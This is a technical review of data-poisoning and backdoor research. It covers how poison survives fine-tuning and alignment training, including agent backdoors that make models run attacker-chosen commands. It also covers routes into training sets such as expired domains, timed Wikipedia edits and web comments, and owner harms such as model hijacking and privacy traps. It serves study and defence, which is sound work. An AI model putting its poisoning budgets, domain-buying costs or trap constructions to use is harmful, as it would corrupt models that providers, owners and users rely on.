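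The attacker's intended error can fail to carry over to a new classifier even when the owner freezes the encoder. Carlini and Terzis trained new last layers on the features of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. When they had poisoned a single photograph, the new classifier made the intended error exactly when the zero-shot classifier did. With backdoors, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable while the new one was not, and they left the reason as an open question.

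Liu and colleagues' attack on object detectors also required one chosen class and weakened sharply with more fine-tuning. The studies are therefore more consistent than they first appear. Training the encoder tends to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer, but a general tendency to err when the trigger is present may survive.

### A false translation that did not last

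Xu and colleagues tested whether poison in a translation system's pretraining data survives clean fine-tuning. They injected between 2 and 8,192 false translations of "immigrant" into a pretraining set of 196,900 pairs, then fine-tuned each system on clean news commentary. The false translation almost disappeared, with an average rate that peaked at 3% and was close to zero in most cases.

That average covers 13 poison budgets, and the smallest of them would have been weak even without fine-tuning. Because the average peaks at 3%, no single budget can have exceeded 39%, but the largest budgets may have done noticeably better than the average.

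The experiment's conditions were also unusually unfavourable to the poison. The fine-tuning set had 361,400 pairs, nearly twice as many as the pretraining set, whereas an owner normally has far less data than the provider. Xu and colleagues also added between 2 and 1,024 correct translations of "immigrant" to the fine-tuning data, which contradicted the poison. This would be realistic for a common word, since the original commentary had 823 examples before the researchers removed them, but less so for a rare trigger that an attacker picks because it is unlikely to appear in owners' data.

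Forgetting alone explains some of the failures. With four or fewer correct translations in the fine-tuning data, the systems often could not produce the word "immigrant", let alone "illegal immigrant". The false translation was most frequent with eight correct examples, which were enough to bring the word back but too few to correct the translation.

The reverse experiment supports the same explanation. Xu and colleagues put correct translations in the pretraining data and poison in the fine-tuning data, and the correct translations gave little protection. They report that little of what the model learned in pretraining persisted, whether it was true or false. The experiment therefore shows that an owner with enough data can overwrite a provider's model, but it is weaker evidence that poison is especially easy to remove.

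### Language models after alignment training

After pretraining, language models go through several more rounds of training, often called alignment training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good conversations. Direct preference optimisation then teaches it to favour the better answer in each pair. In the experiments below, these rounds take the place of the owner's fine-tuning, although one team carried out every stage.

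Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They injected poison equal to 0.1% of the tokens, then applied both rounds of alignment training with clean data. They tested four effects separately:

- Gibberish after a trigger persisted in models of every size, and some models produced it for up to 100% of triggered prompts.
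- Repeating a confidential prompt after a trigger persisted too. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it leaked more of the prompt than an attack that uses carefully worded questions on a clean model.
- A preference for one product over another, or for a false factual comparison, persisted without any trigger.
- Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger did not measurably persist.

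In the last experiment, a safety classifier found no consistent increase in harmful answers, but the trigger still changed the models' behaviour drastically, and they often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn a pattern that calls for a coherent answer. As with the bananas, an attacker who needed a specific output would have failed, but a user who encountered the trigger would often have received a useless answer.

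The gibberish backdoor also survived alignment training with much less poison. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. For comparison, the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues came to about 420,000 tokens. They did not test whether their backdoor survived alignment training, so this result partly fills that gap.

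Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful effect. Their models were agents that operate a computer by issuing commands, and the backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker chose. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. Clean training followed in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks, which rewards the model for completing a task correctly.

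One trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string that somebody would have to plant in something the agent reads. The table shows the success rates after all three stages, averaged over three training runs per model.

| Parameters | Trigger in the user's own request | Planted rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
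| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 tries at every prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command, so these rates are higher than the rates for a single try. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a rate of 92.7% over 32 tries would correspond to about 8% per try, and 10.5% to about 0.3%. Prompts differ in vulnerability, so the true averages per try are probably higher than these estimates. Even a low rate could matter for an agent that thousands of people use. Models without poison never issued the command.

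Later training hardly weakened the backdoor in the largest model. With the natural trigger, success was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the planted string, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Before these stages, success was low because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, and supervised fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor usable. As with the ImageNet models, a provider who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the danger.

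Smaller budgets gave much weaker results when Hu and colleagues tested them on the 4-billion-parameter model with the planted string. Success after all the stages was 20.0% at a budget of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). Each figure comes from a single training run. The last two are in the wrong order for a real trend. The first is nearly twice the three-run average of 10.5%, so chance alone can change these results a great deal.

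The 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, but they had almost no effect here. The finding that the number needed is nearly constant therefore doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for every attack. Running a particular command is a more exact behaviour than producing gibberish, and this backdoor also had to persist through three further rounds of training.

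### What decides survival

How much of the poisoning survives depends on the amount of later training, both in itself and relative to pretraining. The translation systems had more fine-tuning data than pretraining data, and they lost most of what they had learned in pretraining, true or false. Instruction datasets are usually small compared with the pretraining corpus, as *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* notes, and backdoors often survived training on them. When clean training removes a backdoor, it may do so slowly. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate declined gradually. Three versions that started near 100% declined at different rates, so the success rate at the end of poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor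 will last.

CLIP's backdoor survived training on 100,000 clean captions when the model kept matching images to captions, so the amount of clean data can't be the whole explanation. Nothing in those captions contradicted the link between the patch and "banana", and the model still classified photographs by comparing them with text. Language models also keep the same vocabulary from pretraining to deployment, so they can always produce the attacker's output, and clean conversations that lack the trigger do little to weaken the backdoor directly. The skin clinic, by contrast, replaces the provider's last layer, so the high survival rates for language models probably overstate the chance that its model would give the attacker's chosen answer.

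Contradictory examples in the owner's data should make a backdoor fade sooner, but of these experiments only the translation one included them, and there the amount of fine-tuning alone might have been enough. The design of the poison also matters. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents, with the same budget, model size and natural trigger. One gave the 92.7% in the table and the other gave 3.2%. A failed attack in a single study is therefore weak evidence that the same budget is safe.

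The effect of model size is less certain. Attack success rose with model size in every configuration Hu and colleagues tested, and Wan and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters made the error the attacker wanted more than twice as often as one with 770 million. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) highlights Wan's result. But Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase only for leaked prompts, and they cite earlier work that found no clear relation. None of these models is an image classifier, and the largest has 13 billion parameters.

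The most consistent difference is that crude effects survived later training better than exact ones. Gibberish output survived alignment training with 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, and the study of text injected through public discussions found that a general shift in opinion shrank after instruction tuning but did not disappear. Coherent answers to harmful requests did not survive alignment training even with 0.1% poisoned, and the chosen class "banana" did not survive supervised fine-tuning. An attacker who needs the clinic's model to answer "benign" should expect to need more poison, and to fail more often, than one who would accept any wrong answer.

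## Measurements of how samples get into real training sets

In the experiments so far, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. An outsider would need a route the provider leaves open. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured two such routes, expired web domains and Wikipedia edits timed to a scheduled copy of the site. Later studies have traced web comments and state propaganda into collections of text.

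### Lists of web addresses and expired domains

The publishers of many large image datasets release only a list of web addresses, each paired with a caption or class label, because storing and redistributing the pictures would be expensive and could cause privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was released.

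The pictures at a dataset's listed addresses can change between its publication and a later download. Domain names are leased, and when a holder stops paying, anyone can buy the name and serve any picture at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different pictures at the same address.

To measure the exposure, they looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then calculated how many pictures an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most pictures per dollar. The table shows seven of the datasets, and the figures in its last two columns are minimums.

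| Dataset | Label | Entries | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | Name of a person | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% (190 pictures) | 15 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | Name of a person | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% (610) | 7 |
| VGG Face (2015) | Name of a person | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% (4,400) | 3 |
| CC-3M (2018) | Caption | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% (2,600) | 29 |
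| LAION-400M (2021) | Caption | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% (204,000) | 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | Caption | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% (747,000) | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | Caption | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% (232,000) | 7 |

For about $60 a year, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of any of the datasets, which is about 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M. The CLIP backdoors in the previous section needed 75 to 300 pairs in a collection of 3 million.

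Older lists of image URLs tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but even a new list can contain expired domains. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would buy enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. The list had taken nearly a year to compile, and some domains expired before it was finished.

This kind of attack only affects people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the expired domains, so a provider that had kept an older copy would be safe. To find out how many people download them later, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on their domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests there.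 They still recorded more than 800 downloads.

### What the buyer of a domain controls

The buyer of an expired domain chooses the picture served there, but its label stays fixed in the publisher's list. Suppose a provider trains on a list of addresses with class labels, and one labelled "whippet" is on an expired domain. The buyer can serve a photograph of a cat with a yellow square there, and it will enter the training set as a whippet. Dirty-label poison can get in this way even if people have checked the labels, because they approved the original picture before the buyer swapped it.

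The fixed labels limit how much of the poison an attacker can put in one class. If the buyer controlled 0.1% of the addresses in a list the size of ImageNet, spread evenly over its classes, only one or two would be labelled "whippet", although about 150 would be labelled as some breed of dog. Liu and colleagues' attack, which gave 1,300 pictures the same label, would be impossible with these addresses. A trigger that appears across many classes, like the square on ImageNet's dogs, would be easier to plant.

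Buying an expired domain to serve a poisoned picture is closer to injection than to modification, except that the attacker has to choose from labels that already exist. The picture replaces an item in the published list, but the downloader would otherwise have skipped that item because an expired domain returns nothing. The dataset therefore keeps all its clean pictures and gains the attacker's. The owner of a working website who swaps its pictures does replace clean samples, but at these budgets the loss of clean data hardly matters.

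Carlini and colleagues also tested whether poison with fixed captions works. They chose ten ImageNet classes, such as "apple", and for each class found 1,000 captions that contained its name and belonged to pictures on domains that could be bought. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced each class's 1,000 pictures with one unrelated image, then trained a CLIP model. The model put 60% of the target images in their intended classes, and each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter reject nine out of ten harmless pictures. These tests show that fixed captions are enough to poison a provider's model. Both targeted individual pictures and involved no fine-tuning, so they don't show that an owner would inherit the error.

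An attacker has more freedom when a provider collects new data from the web. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes how the makers of CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, took image addresses and alt text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Alt text is the description that a page's author attaches to an image. Someone who publishes a page before such a crawl therefore chooses both the image and its caption, and can add a new pair to the collection.

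An attacker who posts a new image and caption online is less certain to get them into a training set than one who buys an expired domain, since the crawler may miss the page or a filter may reject the pair. LAION-400M, for example, was filtered with an existing CLIP model, which probably removed many pairs whose captions didn't match their images. The buyer of an expired domain avoids both problems because the entry is already on the dataset's list.

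### What publishers have changed

After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six of the datasets began to include hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader detect a changed picture. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

Publishers have mostly kept the list format. LAION (2023), the non-profit behind several of these datasets, described them as offering "only links to content on the public web, with no images". LAION (2024) again published a list of links with text when it released Re-LAION-5B, a version without known links to suspected child abuse material. One part of it now requires users to share their contact details, according to its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. A June 2026 copy of that page showed 4,269 downloads in a month. These are downloads of the list, and it is unknown how many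 people went on to collect the pictures.

Lists of web addresses with class labels are also still in use. *Theia* (2026) uses Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs published in this form. Many of the links are dead, so the download program replaces each failed address with another from the list. It also checks that each file has arrived complete, but a complete file can still contain a different picture from the one that was labelled.

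### Edits timed to a snapshot

Some datasets are snapshots of a source that anyone can edit. Wikipedia, for example, forbids programs from crawling its live site and publishes a full snapshot of the English edition twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies an article before they do, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

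The attack depends on timing, and an outsider can usually predict when the snapshot program will reach a given article to within about 30 minutes, because the program works through the articles in a fixed order on a published schedule. In 18 months of edit records, about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. Carlini and colleagues used these figures to estimate, conservatively, that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia could get into a snapshot. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were higher than the English estimate.

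These estimates come from past records, because the researchers made no edits. Edit limits and account bans would probably stop an attacker from altering close to 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The results also concern text without class labels, and would apply to labelled pictures only if a provider copied an openly editable collection on a predictable schedule.

### Comments on other people's pages

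*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would reach a language model's training data. The researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections, replaced existing comments with their own, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus. They didn't post anything on live sites.

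Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments, so the attacker would write far fewer than 186,000 comments.

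The true number is probably higher than 6,300. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account, moderators may delete some posts, and the attacker can't tell which pages the next crawl will include.

The study also trained models on comments that favoured one of two competing companies, such as Citroën over Renault. It measured poison as a share of tokens, which is much harder to reach than the same share of documents. If each affected page had 500 words of other text, a comment of average length (37.5 words) would make up 7% of the page. Comments in 0.13% of all documents would then be about 0.01% of the text, and an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach even that.

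The table shows how many percentage points the poison shifted models towards the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size. Each cell gives the shift after pretraining and then after instruction tuning on clean data.

| Parameters | 0.1% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.001% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6, then 7.4 | 9.5, then 5.5 | 3.0, then 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1, then 5.6 | 16.0, then 5.3 | 4.7, then 3.1 |
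| 260 million | 19.6, then 4.9 | 15.1, then 2.9 | 6.5, then 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7, then 0.9 | 17.6, then 2.7 | 11.1, then 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0, then 2.6 | 18.7, then 3.3 | 11.2, then 2.3 |

At the highest poison rate, instruction tuning left about 40% of the shift in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. At the lowest rate, which is more realistic for comments, the largest model kept about a fifth of its shift. The remaining shifts are small and don't follow a regular order, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

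The comments in these tests looked like chat transcripts with an AI assistant, which a provider could easily filter out. When the researchers wrote them as ordinary text, which is harder to notice, the largest model shifted by 18.2 points after pretraining, but the effect disappeared after instruction tuning (−0.3 points).

Some providers also use a language model to rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. In a test of this step, claims that favoured one company survived in 65.3% of documents, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. The gibberish backdoor would therefore be among the easiest for a provider to remove by accident, even though it persisted well through alignment training.

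Advertisements did not work as a way to get samples into training sets. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text adverts, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl does not run it.

### Annotation, uploads and contributions

There seem to be no comparable measurements for crowd-sourced labels, photo uploads or contributions to open datasets. Jha and colleagues showed what false labels can do once they are in a dataset, but not how many one person could get past a labelling company's checks.

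The closest field evidence is about links to propaganda sites. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a report by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, says that contributors to Wikipedia and to X's Community Notes, which attach corrections to posts, had cited websites in a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda. Propaganda can therefore spread through volunteers' contributions to sites that model providers collect, though the contributors may have cited these pages in good faith.

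### Documented attempts

Most documented attempts to influence training data involve text. The evidence for each attempt rarely shows all three of these things: that somebody meant to affect models, that the material entered a dataset, and that it changed a model.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl for material from known influence operations. It then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the opening of an article to see whether the model would complete it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open text corpus. Futurism's *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* describes a protest project that supplies faulty code for website owners to hide in their pages, where crawlers might collect it.

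| Material | Intent to affect models | Entry into a dataset | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Almost certain, according to DFRLab | About 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier | Not tested, because most pages are newer than the model's training data |
| An article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster | None shown | At least 17 copies in Common Crawl in 2023 | The model completed it almost word for word |
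| A news site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian operation | None shown | Nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl | The model reproduced none of the text tested |
| Chinese state-coordinated media | None shown | 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX | More favourable answers in a controlled experiment |
| Poison Fountain | Openly declared | None shown | None shown |

Providers filter Common Crawl, a web archive, before training on it. This filtering could explain why no Doppelgänger text was recovered, though a model can learn from a page without being able to reproduce it. Similarly, a model's ability to reproduce the RT article doesn't prove that its opinions changed.

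Press reports also confuse training data with pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covers an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The headline refers to training data, but the NewsGuard statement quoted in the article is about retrieved data. A chatbot can repeat an article it retrieves from the Pravda network even if no such article was in its training set.

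Waight and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of an effect. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model additional pretraining on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Because these documents were concentrated at the end of pretraining, the experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers but doesn't measure how much it has already changed commercial models.

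A source can probably influence a model most where there is little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb web corpora, which made up as much as 17.8% of the data in Uyghur. If clean data weaken poison mainly by contradicting it, a language with few independent sources offers little protection.

For images, the evidence mostly concerns people's intent to poison models. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* mentions artists who use a tool called Nightshade to subtly alter their images before posting them, so that models trained on the images learn the wrong things. It gives no example of a released model damaged this way.

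In the most direct search for poisoned pictures, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains in CC-3M and LAION-400M that had changed hands and begun to serve different pictures. Among CC-3M domains with more than ten pictures, they found one real match, which belonged to a domain reseller that returned an advertisement for every request. They found no malicious domain in LAION-400M, but 183 million of its pictures had changed by August 2022 and they could examine only a few thousand domains by hand, so they could easily have missed a few hundred poisoned pictures.

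There is no publicly proven case of an outsider poisoning a labelled pretraining set.

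## Demonstrated harms to model owners

No real-world case has been proven, so the evidence of harm to owners comes from experiments. These show that an owner could get wrong answers from its model, lose control of how other people use it, or leak its fine-tuning data. But many of the attackers in these experiments had more power than an outsider who adds samples to a provider's dataset. Some poisoned the victim's own training data, and others controlled the pretrained weights.

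### Errors, and why the owner is badly placed to find them

Errors are the harm with the most direct evidence. Adding labelled pictures to ImageNet caused false detections in models later fine-tuned on clean data, most reliably when the owner froze the feature extractor.

A trigger that occurs naturally, unlike a yellow sticker, can do damage without anybody attacking the finished model. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) gives the example of a company that uses a language model to judge whether tweets are favourable. If the phrase "Apple iPhone" is the trigger for "positive", the company will wrongly conclude that the public loves the product, even though ordinary users wrote every tweet. In that study, the poison was in the victim's own training set. For the skin clinic, a comparable trigger might be the ruler that doctors often place beside a lesion. But a trigger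 that common would probably appear in the clinic's own photographs too, and fine-tuning on them would weaken the backdoor.

The clinic did not choose the pretraining data, its accuracy tests will probably miss a rare trigger, and it is unlikely to find the problem by inspecting the weights. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Privacy Backdoors* that users rarely inspect a model's weights before loading them and generally could not verify them anyway.

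Even full access to the provider's data might not reveal the poison. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on text in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison. The models learned to give secret responses to secret prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the text. Somebody who searched the dataset for a suspicious response would find nothing. Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method to help the makers of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it, but an attacker could hide a harmful response the same way.

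### One base model, many owners

Any model built on a poisoned model may inherit the flaw, even if the attacker has never heard of its owner. The flaw may differ between finished models because each owner trains their own last layer.

Sharing a base model also undermines the common safeguard of checking results with a second classifier. Suppose the clinic pays another company to do this, and both classifiers started from the same pretrained weights. If the feature extractor reacts to the square, both could misclassify the same photograph, and the clinic would take their agreement as confirmation. This risk follows from how the models are built, but the experiments on poisoned ImageNet models did not measure it.

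Owners also depend largely on the provider for repair. The provider has to find the poisoned samples, remove them and pretrain again. Each owner then has to download the new weights, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result. An owner that doesn't hear about the problem will keep using the old model.

### Hijacking a model for another task

A hijacked model performs its original task and an extra one for the attacker. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* demonstrates this with a classifier of everyday objects that can also classify handwritten digits.

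The attacker pairs each digit with one of the model's existing classes, for example 0 with "airplane" and 1 with "automobile", then adds pictures of digits to the training set under those labels. Once the model is in use, the attacker submits a picture of a 1, gets the answer "automobile", and translates it back to 1.

Handwritten digits would stand out among photographs of cars and aircraft, so the attacker disguises them with a separate network called the Camouflager. This network takes a digit x_h and an ordinary photograph x_o, and produces a picture x_c that minimises

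‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖,

where F is the feature extractor of some public model. The first term makes the picture look like the photograph, and the second gives it the features of the digit. The attack that made a dog's picture resemble a fish in feature space balances the same two demands.

The researchers added 40,000 disguised digits to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. The model then classified 99% of disguised test digits correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.2%, half a percentage point below that of a clean model. Adding only 10,000 disguised digits worked as well, but they still made up 17% of the combined training set. Digits are also easy to classify. Accuracy on the hijacking task ranged from about 57% to 74% when both the original and hijacking tasks used colour photographs, one of objects and the other of faces.

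*Get a Model!* describes two risks to the owner. The first is accountability, since people may blame the owner for an illegal or unethical service that runs on the owner's model. The paper's example is an ordinary image classifier that secretly recognises faces in pornographic films. The second is parasitic computing, in which the attacker runs an application on the victim's public service and the victim pays for hosting.

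The accountability risk seems the more serious, since the attacker would save little money. The paper puts the cost of hosting a model on Google's service in Europe at $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, and the attacker would use up some of the saving by having to run the Camouflager on every picture before submitting it.

### Would a hijacked model survive fine-tuning?

The paper does not test whether hijacking carries over from a provider's model to an owner's. Some of its experiments started from pretrained networks, and the digit task again reached more than 99%, but the poison was in the data used to adapt those networks.

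A hijacking task would probably survive less well than a simple backdoor, because the attacker's code depends on the provider's classes, which the owner usually discards. If the owner freezes the feature extractor, its features might still separate the ten digits, and the attacker could work out a new code by submitting known digits. But the clinic's model has only two answers, so a single answer could at most show which of two groups a digit belongs to. Full fine-tuning could also disturb the features, and in the earlier experiments exact effects survived later training less well than crude ones.

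Someone who controls the training can avoid the limit on classes. In *CAMH*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) train the model together with an extra layer that converts its output scores into answers to the hijacking task. The attacker keeps this layer and publishes the rest of the model. The method worked even when the hijacking task had four times as many classes as the original task. In their scenario, a company downloads the model from a public marketplace and offers it as a service, which gives the attacker access to the scores. The scenario assumes that the company deploys the model unchanged, so it doesn't show what happens after fine-tuning either.

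### Finding out who is in the owner's data

Fine-tuning data can be sensitive even if nobody sees the individual records. If an attacker knows that a clinic's dataset contains only patients with a certain disease, learning that a particular person is in it reveals that person's diagnosis. In a property inference attack, the attacker tries to learn whether the training data contain examples with some property, such as pictures of a particular person or of older people.

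Tian and colleagues studied a malicious provider that prepares its model for this attack. The provider reserves some features for the property. It trains the feature extractor so that these features are zero for pictures without the property and large for pictures with it.

Training changes each weight in the owner's new layer in proportion to the feature it multiplies. Suppose the attacker has reserved one feature for a target person, and the weight on it starts at 0.02. A picture without that person gives the feature a value of 0, so the weight doesn't change. A picture of the person gives it a value of 5, so with a prediction error of −0.4 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2 to 0.22. An attacker who later reads the weights can tell from this change that the person was in the training data.

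The attacker creates these features by adding a term to the provider's loss function. Let s(x) be the reserved features and r(x) the rest. The extra loss is

α‖s(x)‖ for a picture without the property, and

β max(λ‖r(x)‖ − ‖s(x)‖, 0) for a picture with it.

The first expression pushes the reserved features towards zero. The second penalises the model until the reserved features are at least λ times as large as the others. α and β set the strength of each penalty.

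Tian and colleagues measured the attack's success by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a model trained on some pictures with the property than to one trained on none. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack would have an AUC of 1. The table shows the results when only 10 of the owner's 10,000 pictures had the property.

| Owner's task | Property | AUC, normal provider's model | AUC, manipulated model |
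|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising gender | A specific person | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Detecting smiles | A specific person | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Estimating age | A specific person | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Detecting smiles | Older people | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Estimating age | Asian people | 0.49 | 0.95 |

With 100 such pictures, the AUC was perfect for the manipulated models in all five cases and at most 0.65 for the normal models. The manipulation lowered accuracy by at most 0.9%. An attacker who could only query the finished model needed more examples, but still achieved an AUC above 0.9 when at least 50 of the 10,000 pictures had the property.

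Someone who only injects labelled samples cannot carry out this attack. Labels affect the provider's loss only through the class the model predicts, and no label can make the network keep particular features at zero. An outsider might create a feature that responds to one person by adding many photographs of that person under a single label. But the feature would probably respond to other faces too, and the attacker could not choose which weights would carry the signal. The attack also assumes that the owner freezes the feature extractor, because full fine-tuning could change the reserved features.

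### Property inference with poisoned data

An attacker who can add samples to the victim's own training set doesn't need to control the training. In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) consider companies that pool their data to train a shared model, where one company wants to learn about the others' data.

The attacker designs its samples so that some of the model's answers depend on how common the property is. Suppose the companies train a spam filter on 10,000 clean emails, and the attacker wants to know how many have a negative tone. It adds 1,000 negative emails labelled "spam". If the clean data contain 500 negative emails, all labelled "not spam", the false labels outnumber the true ones and the filter will tend to call negative emails spam. It will tend to call them "not spam" if the clean data contain 2,000, because the true labels are then in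 the majority. The attacker then submits a few negative emails and uses the answers to judge which case is more likely.

In experiments on census records and Enron emails, with about 10% poison, the attack distinguished a higher frequency of the property from a lower one more than 90% of the time. The attacker saw only the predicted labels. The attack worked even for a random feature unrelated to the model's task. *SNAP* (2022) extends this approach to estimating the exact share of records with a property and to testing whether any record has it.

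These results don't apply directly to poisoned pretraining data. If an attacker used this method on a provider, the provider's model would reveal something about the provider's data. To learn about the clinic's data, the attacker would need the conflict between true and false labels to continue through fine-tuning, even though the clinic has different classes and may have replaced the layer that stored the result of that conflict.

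### Weights that record training examples

A malicious provider can even make the owner's model store whole training examples. In *Privacy Backdoors* (a separate paper from the one by Wen and colleagues), Feng and Tramèr (2024) build "data traps" into a pretrained model to do this.

A trap is a unit that computes ReLU(w·x + b), with w and b set so that very few inputs activate it. When an input x activates it, training changes the weights w by −ηδx and the offset b by −ηδ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the gradient at the unit. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x. For example, if x = (0.2, 0.7), η = 0.1 and δ = 20, the weights change by (−0.4, −1.4) and the offset by −2, and the ratio is (0.2, 0.7).

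Later training would normally distort the training example recorded in the weights. To prevent this, Feng and Tramèr connect the trap to the output so that the first input that activates it also disables it. The example then stays in the weights until training ends, even when the owner trains every layer. They recovered recognisable photographs from an image transformer and nearly perfect questions from a language model.

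The trap switches off only if the model misclassifies the captured input, which has a probability of about 1 − 1/C for C classes. That is 99.9% for a thousand classes but only 50% for the skin clinic's two-class model. A trap that stays on can mix many inputs and, in a transformer, can ruin the model's accuracy. Feng and Tramèr therefore used fewer traps than classes, so a two-class model is a poor target for this design.

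Their most powerful attack also requires the attacker to read the finished weights, which the clinic might never publish. With queries alone, they recovered training images only from a simple network, but they could tell with certainty whether a known example had been in the training data. These results also matter for owners who use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model. In their tests, the information leaked was close to the maximum the guarantee allows, so an owner who accepts a loose guarantee, hoping that real leaks will be smaller, could be mistaken.

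Wen and colleagues also test whether a known record was in the owner's data, but with a simpler attack. They retrain a pretrained model to change its loss on the target records before the owner fine-tunes it. For image models they raise the loss, and fine-tuning then lowers it sharply on any target the owner trains on. For language models they lower the loss, and fine-tuning keeps it low mainly for the targets in the owner's data.

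When CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet, the attack identified 18.8% of the training records if the starting model was clean and 50.3% if it was poisoned. When the owner trained only the last layer, the figure rose from 2.4% to 32.4%. For a language model fine-tuned on text containing personal details, it rose from 4.9% to 87.4%, but each record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which made it easier to memorise. In every case, the attack wrongly flagged 1% of the records not used in training.

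Of the attacks that require control of the weights, this one looks the easiest to imitate with injected data. Ordinary training lowers a language model's loss on the records in its training data, so an outsider who has the target record could post copies of it where the provider collects text. The effect would probably be much weaker, because the copies would be scattered through the whole pretraining run, whereas Wen and colleagues retrained a finished model for 3,000 steps and gave the target records a quarter of the weight in the loss.

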